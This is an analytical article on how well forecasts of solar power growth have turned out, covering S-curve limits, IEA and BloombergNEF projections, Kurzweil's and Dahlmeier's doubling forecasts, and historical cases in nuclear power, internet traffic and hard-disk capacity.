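All these curves match the actual fleet in 2025. With the first set of years, the logistic curve levels off at 3.7 TW, not far above the 3.5 TW the world may have at the end of 2026. The Gompertz curve through the same points levels off at 270 TW. Moving the first point from 2005 to 2011 triples the logistic limit and multiplies the Gompertz limit by about 5,000. With the most recent years, neither curve has a limit, because the fleet grew faster after 2020 than in the five years before.

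Fitting more data points doesn't solve the problem. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) fitted S-curves to simulated data, for which the true K is known. For both logistic and Gompertz curves, the estimates of K varied widely and were too low on average, sometimes even when the data covered 30% of the curve. The estimates of the growth rate were nearly right, because the growth rate shows up in the data from the start.

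Wagenvoort also proposes a correction. The forecaster simulates many histories with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fits fall short of the known K, and scales up the real estimate to match. This works only if the real data vary in the same way as the simulated data.

Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, fitted simple curves to solar's share of world electricity up to 2015 and extended them to 2023. The logistic curve gave 1.5% and the exponential gave 12%, while the actual share was 5.3%.

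Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing K themselves. *Electricity in international comparison* (Kleidon, Lesch and Conser, 2025) sets K to a region's total electricity use and plots N/(K − N) on a logarithmic scale, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line. The combined output of solar and wind from 2000 to 2024 followed such a line in Germany, the EU, the United States, China, India and the world.

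However, a straight line is weak evidence for this choice of K, because an exponential looks almost the same on such a plot while the share is small. Germany is a better test, since solar and wind generated more electricity there in 2024 than fossil fuels did. The limit can also move with demand. China's electricity generation grew from just over 1,000 TWh in 2000 to more than 10,000 TWh in 2024, and synthetic fuels could raise demand for solar power well above current electricity use.

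### Evidence on when growth slows

Researchers can't infer the limit from solar's own early growth, so they have looked at how growth slowed for other energy sources and in individual countries. Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh proposed two rules in *Nature* in 2009. Under the first, a new energy source grows exponentially for a few decades, by about 26% a year, until it supplies around 1% of the world's energy. Under the second, its growth then becomes linear, with roughly constant additions each year, until it reaches its final market share. Shell's *growing pains* (2009) describes the exponential phase as a thousandfold increase over 30 years.

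Slides from the National Academies give two reasons for the change. Companies avoid building more factories than they can keep busy, and owners are reluctant to retire plants that still work. Linear growth would also prevent the overshoot. If manufacturers made 2.5 TW of panels a year for 30 years, they would fill a 75 TW fleet just as the first panels wore out, and could then continue at the same rate.

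Solar has already broken the rule for the exponential phase, because its fleet grew about a thousandfold in the 21 years from 2004 to 2025. By 2024 its electricity equaled just over 1% of the world's total energy use of about 20 TW. Growth in annual installations then slowed, and installations are expected to fall in 2026. Kramer and Haigh's rule predicts this slowdown, but Chinese policy explains much of it, and growth has paused before.

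*National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) fitted S-curves to data from the 60 largest electricity markets to measure how fast solar grew in each country at its peak. Most countries where solar or wind had taken off were already past their fastest growth. At its peak, solar typically added 0.6% of a country's electricity supply per year, with the middle half of countries between 0.4% and 0.9%. Chile was the fastest at 1.8%, according to *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, a Breakthrough Institute article by the same researchers. Large countries rarely exceeded Japan's 1.1%.

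Countries that adopted solar later did not grow it faster, even though panels had become much cheaper. The researchers suggest that the conditions that delayed solar there, such as less favourable politics and economics, also slowed its growth. If solar added less than 1.1% of electricity supply each year in every country, it would also add less than 1.1% worldwide, because the world rate is an average of the national rates. Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C needed solar to add more than 1.4% of the world's electricity supply each year.

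But world production can keep rising after the early markets slow down, because countries reach their peaks at different times. Italy's installations collapsed after 2011, but annual world installations have grown 22-fold since then. A country's peak can also be temporary, and providing the same percentage of its electricity takes more panels each year as the total supply grows.

Recent growth supports this objection. World solar generation rose by about 640 TWh in 2025, equal to 2.1% of the world's electricity supply. That is faster than Chile's peak rate in the 2021 study. The study's maximum rates described growth up to that time and were not lasting limits.

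Newer projections by Jakhmola and colleagues, who include Cherp and two co-authors of the 2021 study, allow for more than one period of fast growth. The team found that growth in many countries had slowed and then accelerated again, often after a change in policy. To project the world total, they simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, in which countries adopt solar at different times and follow one S-curve or two in succession. They then trained a machine-learning model to infer world growth from the countries furthest along in adopting solar.

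The method projects r and the peak rate rK/4 instead of estimating K directly, because estimates of the peak rate change much less than estimates of K as new data arrive. Using only data up to 2015, it projected a solar share of 4.8% in 2023, close to the actual 5.3%.

Its median projection is that solar will supply 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and 20.8% in 2050, with a 90% range of 9.8% to 46.5% for 2050. If electricity supply grows by 3% a year, the 2050 median is about 13,000 TWh, which would take 13 TW of panels at a capacity factor of 12%. Net additions would then average only 0.4 TW a year from 2026 to 2050, well below the 0.7 TW installed in 2025. Production would probably not double again before 2050.

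Wagenvoort uses 120 historical growth curves and gets a very different result, mostly because the S-curve is less symmetrical than the logistic. The median forecast for 2050 is about 80,000 TWh of solar energy a year, six times as much, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000 TWh. Generating the median amount at a capacity factor of 12% would require 76 TW of panels, close to the 75 TW example. Net additions would average 2.9 TW a year.

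Both methods did well when their developers tested them on past data, so those tests alone don't settle the disagreement. The latest growth supports a higher projection than the median from Jakhmola and colleagues. Solar's share of world electricity rose by nearly two percentage points in 2025, to 9%. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach about 18% in 2030, around the top of their 90% range. But that pace is weak evidence about 2050, when grids could limit solar or solar could be making fuel.

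### Combining S-curves with learning curves

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) treat future growth as a choice. They wrote three scenarios for the world's energy system up to 2070 and calculated the cost of each. In the fastest scenario, solar, wind and batteries grow for about another decade at rates somewhat below their long-term trends. Once they dominate the energy system, their growth slows to 2% a year.

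The researchers then forecast costs by applying a learning curve to each scenario's cumulative production. They added random variation based on past forecast errors to get a range of costs for each year. In the fastest scenario, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is $2 to $40 per MWh. They found a roughly 80% chance that this scenario would cost less overall than continuing to rely on fossil fuels.

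Even slow final growth adds to production. If panels last 30 years, a 75 TW fleet growing by 2% a year would need about 3.3 TW of new panels annually, a third more than if its size were constant.

The main weakness of this approach is that forecast production doesn't respond to costs. If solar turned out to be expensive, people would buy less of it and use cheaper alternatives, and Way and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for this. Jakhmola and colleagues object more generally to extending exponential growth or fixing K in advance, since nobody can tell from early growth what will eventually slow it down.

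Way and colleagues address a different problem, which arises in models that calculate costs and deployment from each other. Small errors in such models can grow quickly, so modellers limit how fast solar can expand, and those limits have so far been much too strict. Way's group is also sceptical of fitted S-curves. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them and, according to Wagenvoort, found that fits to different parts of solar's record gave widely varying forecasts.

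Choosing a scenario is a reasonable way to compare the costs of different policies, but it doesn't predict how many panels the world will make. More recent cost forecasts have the same limitation. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) assumes that total solar capacity will grow by 30% a year and suggests the scenarios of Way and colleagues as an alternative.

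## How solar growth forecasts have turned out

People who extended the trend in solar growth mostly predicted too much solar energy, though several had the growth rate nearly right. The International Energy Agency's scenarios assumed that growth would soon stop, and one of them was too low by a factor of 12.

The table lists the main forecasts by date. Outcomes come from the IEA PVPS series wherever it covers the quantity, except in the row for the IEA's 2010 outlook, which uses IRENA's count. The last column shows the quantity's actual doubling time from the forecast's starting data to 2025.

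| Forecast | Quantity | Assumed doubling time | Prediction | Outcome | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2008 | Share of world energy | 2 years | 100% in 2028 | 1.6% in 2025 | 2.1 years (fleet) |
| IEA outlook, 2010 | Fleet | 5.2 years | 197 GW in 2025 | 2,383 GW | 2.4 years |
| Farmer and Lafond, 2015 | Share of world energy, counted as fuel | 2.1 years | 20% in 2027 | about 4% in 2025 | 2.8 years |
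| Kurzweil, 2016 | Share of world energy | 2 years | 100% in 2028 | 8% to 9% of electricity in 2025 | just over 3 years (electricity) |
| IEA outlook, 2018 | Annual installations | no growth | about 100 GW a year | 698 GW in 2025 | 2.9 years |
| Trend that the IEA doubted | Annual installations | 2.9 years | 656 GW in 2025 | 698 GW | 2.9 years |
| Dahlmeier, 2023 | Fleet | 2.3 years | 14 TW in 2030 | 3.0 TW in 2025 | 2.3 years |
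| BloombergNEF, December 2025 | Annual installations | none (a 1% fall) | 649 GW in 2026 | about 556 GW | none (a 15% fall) |

### Kurzweil's two-year doublings

In early 2008 Ray Kurzweil said that solar power was doubling every two years. At that pace, it would grow about 1,000-fold in 20 years, which Kurzweil said would be enough to meet all the world's energy needs (Econlib, 2008).

Growth has stayed close to one doubling every two years. Installed solar capacity rose from 8.1 GW at the end of 2007 to 2,974 GW at the end of 2025, doubling every 2.1 years on average. If the world installs about 550 GW in 2026 and slightly more in 2027, capacity will have doubled nine times in 20 years instead of ten.

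The starting share was too high. For ten doublings to reach 100%, solar would already have had to supply about 0.1% of the world's energy. But the panels in service at the end of 2007 produced about 1 GW on average, while the world used around 16 TW, so the share was about 0.006%. A thousandfold increase would have brought solar to 6% of the energy used in 2008, or a little over 40% of the electricity.

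World energy demand rose by 1.3%, or 8 exajoules, in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). That implies a total of about 620 exajoules, an average of just under 20 TW. The 2,778 TWh that solar panels generated equals 10 exajoules, or 1.6% of that total. Solar would have to double six more times in about three years to reach 100% of demand in 2028.

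The economist Arnold Kling doubted the forecast on Econlib at the time. He argued that solar would stop doubling every two years if nobody found a cheap and scalable version, and would double faster if somebody did. He thought an average of two years over two decades would be very lucky. Growth has come close to that average, and the doubling time he doubted has proved the most accurate part of the prediction.

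Kurzweil repeated the forecast in 2016 with new numbers. He still expected solar to supply 100% of the world's energy by 2028, because its share had grown from 0.5% in 2012 to 2% and needed six more doublings, or 12 years, according to CleanTechnica's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil Predicts Solar Industry Dominance In 12 Years*.

These shares are much closer to solar's share of electricity than to its share of energy. At a capacity factor of 12%, the panels in service during 2012 generated about 90 TWh, which was 0.4% of the world's electricity but less than 0.1% of its energy. Even as a share of electricity, 2% was too high for 2016, when solar supplied between 1% and 1.5%.

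Solar supplied just over 8% of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* reports a SolarPower Europe figure of around 9%. The share was 0.5% in 2012, so it doubled about four times in 13 years, or once every three years and a bit. Doubling every two years would have raised it to 45%.

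Solar's share of electricity doubled more slowly than the solar fleet, which took 2.7 years to double over the same period. One reason is that electricity use was growing too.

In 2016, Kurzweil put solar six doublings from a 100% share. If that forecast is about all energy, as he said, it was roughly nine years early, because solar's share was 1.6% in 2025, which is about six doublings from 100%.

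Kurzweil also argued that sunlight would not run out, because meeting all the world's energy needs would take only one part in 10,000 of it. That is about right, since those needs, at 20 TW, are roughly one part in 9,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Panels would have to catch about five times that much light, because they convert only a fifth of it to electricity. But plentiful sunlight doesn't show that people will buy enough panels to keep production doubling.

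In the Fortune article *Solar power is "the new king of electricity"*, Colvin (2020) tested only the growth rate. Colvin calculated that two-year doublings would give either 448 GW of panels in 2019 or 1,120 GW in 2020, depending on the starting year. The IEA's figures at the time were 633 GW for 2019 and 770 GW for 2020. Because these lie between the two predictions, Colvin concluded that Kurzweil was right again.

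The lower prediction is six doublings from 7 GW in 2007. Reaching 1,120 GW in 2020 through six doublings would have required 17.5 GW in 2008, but only about 15 GW was in service by the end of that year. Six doublings from 15 GW give 960 GW, 23% above the 780 GW that IEA PVPS later recorded.

The choice of starting year matters so much because the fleet grew by about 85% in 2008. Starting a forecast after such a boom means assuming that the industry will keep the lead it gained over the trend. The year in which the forecast is checked matters too. The prediction based on 2007 was 29% too low in 2019, but extending it to 2025 gives 3,584 GW, which is 21% too high.

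### A fifth of the world's energy by 2027

Farmer and Lafond added a short extrapolation of solar energy to their study of technology costs. They were responding to sceptics who said that solar could not grow fast enough to matter for the climate. In data from the oil company BP, solar energy had grown by an average of 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while the world's total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year since 1965. Solar supplied 0.22% of the total. They chose 20% as a somewhat arbitrary target and solved

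0.0022 × 1.425^t = 0.20 × 1.026^t

Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(0.20/0.0022) / ln(1.425/1.026) = 13.7 years

which leads to 2027.

A fair test has to count energy as BP did. BP credited solar with the fuel a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity, about 2.6 units of fuel for each unit of electricity. By that method, solar supplied about 4% of the world's energy in 2025, instead of 1.6%. The extrapolation gives 11% for that year, nearly three times the actual share. If the world installs 550 to 600 GW of solar a year, the share will reach about 6% in 2027, less than a third of the prediction.

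Almost all of the error comes from solar's growth rate. From 2013 to 2025 the fleet grew by 29% a year instead of the assumed 42.5%, so it became 21 times as large instead of 70 times. World energy use also grew more slowly than the assumed 2.6% a year, which raised solar's share and offset a little of the error.

A 30-year average was a poor guide to the next decade because it included many years when the world had hardly any panels. Growth was already slowing when Farmer and Lafond wrote their paper. The world's installed solar capacity had grown by more than 75% in both 2010 and 2011, but by 42% in 2012 and 37% in 2013.

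The extrapolation did better at forecasting the date. Solar's share of energy doubled every 2.8 years instead of every 2.1. At that pace it would reach 20% in about 2032, five years later than forecast. It will probably take longer, because annual installations have stopped growing for now.

Farmer and Lafond presented the calculation as only an extrapolation, without good error estimates. They warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. They also compared the calculation with the IEA's most optimistic scenario for renewables, in which solar panels generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, a figure the agency had recently raised from 11%.

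If solar's share of electricity keeps rising at its 2025 pace, it will reach 16% around 2029, about two decades ahead of the scenario. Farmer and Lafond were much too optimistic about 2027, but they were right that solar could grow far faster than the agency assumed.

### The flat lines in the IEA's outlooks

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* contains several scenarios, and for a long time the central one was the New Policies Scenario. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares the 2010 edition's projection with the capacity IRENA later recorded.

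| Year | Fleet in the 2010 outlook (GW) | Actual fleet (GW) | Actual divided by projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 57 | 222 | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 110 | 710 | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 197 | 2,383 | 12.1 |

The outlook had 294 GW in service in 2030. The world passed that level in 2017, 13 years early.

The projected fleet grows, but annual installations stay low. The figures work out to about 11 GW of new panels a year from 2015 to 2020, 17 GW a year from 2020 to 2025 and 19 GW a year after that. The world installed 17 GW in 2010, so the scenario included almost no growth in the annual market over two decades.

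Later editions repeated the pattern from a higher starting point. The researcher Auke Hoekstra charted each edition's projection of annual installations against the actual figures. The actual line rises steeply, and a nearly horizontal line branches off it for each edition. Koomey notes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the agency raised its starting level each year to match the latest data but hardly changed the trend that followed.

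The central scenario in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook 2018 kept solar installations at roughly 100 GW a year for two decades. Actual installations in 2025 were about seven times as high. At 100 GW a year, total capacity would have grown from 411 GW at the end of 2017 to about 1.2 TW in 2025, but it reached 3.0 TW. The error in total capacity is proportionally smaller because the total includes panels already in service when the agency made the projection.

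Even the agency's more ambitious scenarios had too little solar. Koomey found that annual installations by 2040 were about twice as high in its Sustainable Development Scenario, which assumed stronger climate policies, as in the central scenario. Actual annual installations passed 200 GW in 2022.

**Scenarios and stated policies.** The IEA defends these scenarios by saying that they show where existing and announced policies would lead and are not forecasts. In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, a commentary written after the 2018 outlook, the agency argued that policy had been the main driver of growth, and that the combined goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW of new panels a year. Stronger action on climate and air pollution would raise that to about 120 GW.

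Four of those five markets added about 530 GW in 2025. According to the IEA, China added nearly 370 GW, the European Union almost 70 GW and India almost 50 GW. The United States installed 43 GW.

The defence has some merit, because governments kept changing their policies. In 2008 China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised that target to 105 GW. An analyst who took the 2008 target literally would have been wrong about China even with no modelling errors.

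But changing policies don't explain why growth stops at the start of each projection. Koomey asks why policies that had produced a decade of growth would produce none if governments kept them. The scenarios also leave out the effect of falling costs. Installing 100 GW a year for two decades would raise total capacity to nearly six times its 2017 level. At Koomey's learning rate of 20% to 25% per doubling, that would cut the cost of panels roughly in half, which should attract more buyers.

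Koomey suspects that the agency's model contained arbitrary limits on solar's share of the electricity supply. An earlier study that Koomey co-wrote found three layers of such limits in a model the US government used. These limits held back wind power in the model even when the researchers assumed high carbon taxes.

Analysts also underestimated how quickly panels would get cheaper. In a review of almost 3,000 price forecasts, the average predicted decline between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and the most optimistic was 6%. Prices actually fell by 15% a year, according to pv magazine. That error alone would have led any model that bases future sales on costs to project too few panels.

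The most ambitious scenarios that the environmental group Greenpeace published around 2010 came closer. They had hundreds of gigawatts of panels in service by 2020, several times as many as the IEA's outlook of the same year. Greenpeace designed them to show what strong climate policy could achieve, so they, like the IEA's, were not pure forecasts. Solar growth has since exceeded the Greenpeace scenarios too.

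### The growth path that the IEA doubted

In the same commentary, the IEA calculated what would happen if solar installations kept growing exponentially. Annual installations had grown by 27% a year over five years and reached 97 GW in 2017. At that pace they would double about every three years, pass 200 GW in 2020 and exceed 2,100 GW in 2030. The agency thought this unlikely, partly because installations in 2030 would be more than six times the total capacity of power plants of all types built in 2015.

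The next table compares that path with the IEA PVPS series. Its last column uses the range of forecasts for 2026 and 2030 from the IEA, BloombergNEF and SolarPower Europe.

| Year | Path growing 27% a year (GW) | Actual or expected installations (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 97 | 103 |
| 2018 | 123 | 109 |
| 2019 | 156 | 114 |
| 2020 | 199 | 146 |
| 2021 | 252 | 173 |
| 2022 | 320 | 242 |
| 2023 | 407 | 465 |
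| 2024 | 517 | 601 |
| 2025 | 656 | 698 |
| 2026 | 834 | 547–612 (expected) |
| 2030 | 2,170 | 632–864 (expected) |

From 2017 to 2025, installations grew by an average of 27% a year, the rate the agency had questioned. For the first few years the agency's doubts seemed justified, and by 2021 installations were 31% below the path. Then they nearly doubled in 2023 and overtook it.

The match also holds for other counts that measure the panels' DC rating. SolarPower Europe's 664 GW for 2025 is within 2% of the path. IRENA's 511 GW, which is closer to an AC rating, is 22% below it. According to Øvrebø, the IEA first counted 605 GW and now counts 634 GW.

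Extending the trend in 2017 would therefore have predicted 2025 almost exactly, while assuming a flat market would have given a figure too low by a factor of seven. But the trend gives 834 GW for 2026, about 50% more than the IEA now expects. To return to the trend by 2030, installations would have to grow by about 40% a year from 2026.

The agency's reasons for doubting solar's growth held up better than its forecasts. It argued that low costs would not guarantee growth, because midday electricity loses value as solar's share rises. For India, it calculated that solar's share would exceed 10% in 2030 and that solar would become less competitive after that, even if costs kept falling. The effect was real, but it took hold only after the market had grown sixfold.

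The commentary used onshore wind as a warning because annual installations had fallen from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017, even as costs declined. Wind installations later recovered, reaching about 160 GW in 2025 according to the IEA, though that figure includes offshore wind.

### A forecast of 14 TW by 2030

The consulting firm DR Dahlmeier Financial Risk Management published a trend forecast in pv magazine in 2023. The firm noted that solar capacity had doubled about every two years for 48 years, and that each doubling had lowered prices by around 23%. It expected total installed capacity to grow from 1.24 TW in 2022 to about 14 TW in 2030, with 2.8 TW of new panels in 2029. It thought exponential growth was unlikely to slow before 2030 and would probably last until at least 2034.

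This forecast was almost exactly on schedule at the end of 2025. To grow steadily from 1.24 TW to 14 TW, solar capacity would have to double every 2.3 years, which would put it at 3.1 TW in 2025. Actual capacity was 3.0 TW.

Reaching 14 TW now looks very unlikely. The world would have to install another 11 TW in five years, or 2.2 TW a year, and it has never installed more than 0.7 TW in a year. The IEA's latest outlook implies about 6 TW of installed capacity at the end of 2030. Most of the growth in an exponential forecast comes in the last few years, so being on schedule after three of the eight years was weak evidence that the forecast would turn out right.

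Prices, by contrast, fell faster than forecast. Dahlmeier expected panel prices to fall from 22 cents per watt in mid-2023 to 9.7 cents in 2030. They dropped below 10 cents in May 2024, about six years early, when the fleet had not yet doubled from its 2022 size. Even at the low price that Dahlmeier associated with 14 TW of panels, installations grew by only 16% in 2025 and then began to fall.

Dahlmeier contrasted its forecast with one from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which put the fleet at 3.65 TW in 2030. At the present pace, the world will pass that level early in 2027, nearly four years ahead of forecast. The two forecasts differed by almost a factor of four, and the outcome will probably fall well inside that range.

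### The forecasts for 2026

After many years of forecasts that were too low, analysts overestimated installations for 2026. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected installations to fall by 0.9%, from 655 GW to 649 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026*. S&P Global Energy expected a drop of less than 10%.

BloombergNEF has since cut its forecast twice. The table uses figures from Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026), with the rest of the world calculated as the difference.

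| Date of forecast | World in 2026 (GW) | China (GW) | Rest of the world (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 649 | 341 | 308 |
| August 2026 | 649 | about 311 | about 338 |
| October 2026 | 584 | 271 | 313 |
| November 2026 | 556 | 243 | 313 |

Between December and August, BloombergNEF lowered its forecast for China by about 30 GW and raised its forecast for the rest of the world by the same amount, so the total didn't change. *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that China then slowed more than the firm expected. The August forecast, made with more than half the year over, was 93 GW higher than the latest one, and China accounts for almost three-quarters of that difference.

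SolarPower Europe's June forecast of 612 GW now looks too high as well. It assumed that Chinese installations would fall by 24%, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), but BloombergNEF now expects a fall of 37%.

A simple trend forecast did worse than any of these. The random walk fitted to growth from 2015 to 2025 gives a central projection of 0.91 TW for 2026, with about a 3% chance of a fall of 15% or more.

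BloombergNEF, quoted in Joule Post, says 2026 is the year when forecasts "turn out to have been too optimistic", after nearly two decades in which most analysts seriously underestimated growth. It attributes this to saturation in major markets and calls the situation "uncharted territory". But SolarPower Europe warned in June against mistaking the decline for a structural slowdown, because it expected installations to keep growing in every region outside China. The two explanations imply very different forecasts for the rest of the decade.

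### What forecasters now expect for 2030

The IEA expects the world to install 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, according to Øvrebø. Each forecast is within 1% of the organisation's own figure for 2025. In both forecasts, installations recover by about 4% a year after 2026, which is a doubling time of 16 to 19 years. If installations had kept growing by 27% a year from 2017, they would reach about 2,170 GW in 2030, more than three times either forecast.

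Forecasters became less optimistic only recently. In mid-2025, BloombergNEF's most optimistic outlook for 2030 was more than 200 GW higher. The IEA had also become more optimistic before the slowdown. In 2024 it forecast 5,500 GW of new renewable capacity by 2030, then cut this to 4,600 GW a year later because of policy changes in the United States and China, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts*. Solar made up about 80% of the lower figure. In its 2026 outlook, the agency also reduced its forecast for Chinese renewables by almost 116 GW.

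The agency is again forecasting nearly flat annual solar installations. Before the latest revision, it expected them to average around 540 GW a year through 2035, according to TaiyangNews. Its current figure for 2026 is 547 GW, so installations may start out close to the forecast this time.

Past experience is a reason to doubt the new flat forecast: after the slowdown of 2018 and 2019, the market grew sixfold in six years. In *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, Hannam (November 2026) reported on a new book that charts the agency's consistent underestimates.

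There are also reasons to take the forecast more seriously this time. Solar supplied about 2% of the world's electricity in 2018, so few countries had a midday surplus. It now supplies over 8%, and midday surpluses are common. BloombergNEF's forecast is also close to the IEA's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both were reacting to the same collapse in Chinese demand.

The outcome could lie between the flat line and the old trend. If installations grew from 547 GW in 2026 by 13% a year, about half their earlier rate, they would reach 890 GW in 2030. SolarPower Europe forecasts a similar figure, 864 GW.

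## How growth forecasts for other technologies have turned out

Forecasters have made similar projections for many other technologies, and some projections gave a growth rate and a date that has since passed. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for solar, because it was also a new way to generate electricity and its capacity once doubled every few years.

### Nuclear power

The world had 7.1 GW of nuclear plants in 1965. In 1975 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the total to reach 92 GW by the end of the year, a doubling every 2.7 years. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, a paper by Goodman and Krymm on the agency's projections, forecast 3,600 GW for 2000 and put the maximum at 5,300 GW. The actual total in 2000 was about 350 GW.

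Goodman and Krymm assumed that the doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 years in the late 1970s to about seven in the 1990s, whereas a naive extrapolation would have given 56,000 GW. Their forecast was still ten times too high, because capacity doubled only about every 13 years over the whole period. They also listed a range from the US Atomic Energy Commission, and even the bottom of that range, 2,450 GW, was seven times the outcome.

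Much of the error came from overestimating electricity demand. The forecast had nuclear plants making up almost 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was roughly 3,500 GW. Overestimating demand therefore made the forecast too high by a factor of about 2.6, and overestimating nuclear's share, which was 10% instead of 40%, made it too high by another factor of four.

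Electricity use had grown by 7% to 8% a year for decades, and planners expected that to continue. In France they assumed demand would double every ten years. The 1973 report behind the country's main reactor programme forecast demand of 750 TWh in 2000, but actual demand was around 430 TWh, according to the French energy group Global Chance.

Goodman and Krymm expected the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 to help nuclear power. They calculated that a nuclear plant would save $70 a year in fuel per kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay its higher construction cost within three to four years. But demand for electricity grew more slowly after the crisis, and utilities cancelled or delayed plants (IAEA, 1989). The IAEA repeatedly lowered its projections during the 1980s.

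Unlike solar power, nuclear power also did not get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of electricity from new US plants doubled or tripled, and that US cost forecasts were about three times too low for several decades.

Growth in nuclear power took years to fade, probably because utilities were still finishing plants they had ordered earlier. Nuclear output grew by 24% a year in the 1970s and about 15% a year from 1980 to 1985, according to IAEA figures. Capacity was only 370 GW at the end of 2006, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007).

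Forecasts for a nearer date were also unstable. In 1962, US nuclear capacity was forecast to reach 40 GW by 1980. The forecast for 1980 rose to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 GW, so the oldest forecast was the closest. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, forecasters became too pessimistic. According to Nuclear Engineering International, even the US government's 1999 projection of nuclear power in 2000 was too low, because operators were extending the lives of their plants and running them with less downtime.

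### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

In the late 1990s, many people in the telecoms industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Odlyzko later linked this claim to the carrier WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNet. UUNet ran the largest of the long-distance networks that form the internet's backbone, so people took its figures seriously.

In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Coffman and Odlyzko compared the claim with data on US backbones. Traffic grew from 1 terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes) a month in December 1990 to 16.3 TB in December 1994, doubling every year. It then grew to about 1,500 TB by the end of 1996, doubling every 3.7 months, as the internet reached the general public. By December 2000 it was between 20,000 and 35,000 TB, so the doubling time had returned to about a year.

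The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was roughly true for two years, but people repeated it for several more. If traffic had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996, it would have reached 37 million TB a month in December 2000, more than 1,000 times the actual amount. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving 5 megabits per second around the clock by 2000, about 90 times what a dial-up modem could carry.

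Hardly anyone did this arithmetic, though it takes only a few minutes. Reports from network operators also seemed to confirm that demand was unlimited. When Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, its press release described brisk use of the new capacity, but its own logs recorded a rise in traffic of less than a third.

Telecoms companies built far too much capacity. A company that planned two years ahead using the 100-day figure would have prepared for traffic to grow almost 160-fold, but traffic grew only about fourfold. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecoms crash of 2000 to investors realising how far capacity exceeded traffic. Demand kept growing fast through the crash, and Odlyzko (2002) estimated in *Bytes and bits* that traffic doubled again in 2001.

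### Hard disks

Journalists named the rapid growth in disk capacity "Kryder's law" after Mark Kryder, who was head of research at the disk manufacturer Seagate. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed that the amount of data per square inch of disk would keep growing by about 40% a year, doubling every 2.1 years. They projected that in 2020 a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 TB and cost about $40.

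The capacity of drives of this kind levelled off at 2 TB. Seagate reached that capacity in 2016, according to Shilov's *Seagate Begins to Ship 2.5-Inch, 7mm Thick 2 TB Mobile Hard Drives* (2016), and Toshiba's *MQ04 Series* has the same maximum. The projection of 40 TB was therefore 20 times too high. A news article about the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gives the projected capacity as 14 TB, which would still have been seven times too high.

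Seagate's 5 TB drive in the 2.5-inch format needed five disks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Expands Barracuda Series With 5TB 2.5" HDDs, Embiggens FireCuda SSHDs*. The portable version cost $150 to $160, according to AnandTech's *Seagate Introduces BarraCuda 2.5” HDDs with Up to 5 TB Capacity* (2016). That is at least $30 per terabyte, whereas Kryder and Kim projected $1 for 2020.

The projection depended on a technology that wasn't ready. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009), a set of Seagate's own slides from the same year, also assumed 40% annual growth, but expected the existing recording method to reach its limit at 0.5 to 1 terabit per square inch. Going further would take a new method, such as heating each spot on the disk while writing to it. Seagate's drives of 2016 stored about 1.3 terabits per square inch. According to *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog,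 2025), heated recording only began to reach customers 23 years after Seagate first demonstrated it. By then, density was growing by just 8% a year, a rate that doubles it every nine years.

The slowdown was visible before Kryder and Kim wrote their paper. In *Could cloud storage be disrupted in the next decade?* (2020), Chatzieleftheriou, Stefanovici and colleagues report that drive capacity doubled about every two years from 1995 to 2005, and that density growth then began to slow. Manufacturers compensated by fitting more disks into each drive and later filling drives with helium, which let them make the disks thinner. A forecaster who looked only at drive capacity could have missed the slowdown.

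By 2014, disk storage cost more than seven times what it would have if prices had kept falling at their usual pace from 2010, according to DSHR's Blog (2016). Floods in Thailand damaged disk factories in 2011, but the slowdown had already started. To meet the projection, manufacturers would have had to increase capacity 40-fold in the six years after 2014, or 85% a year. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) concluded that this would not happen.

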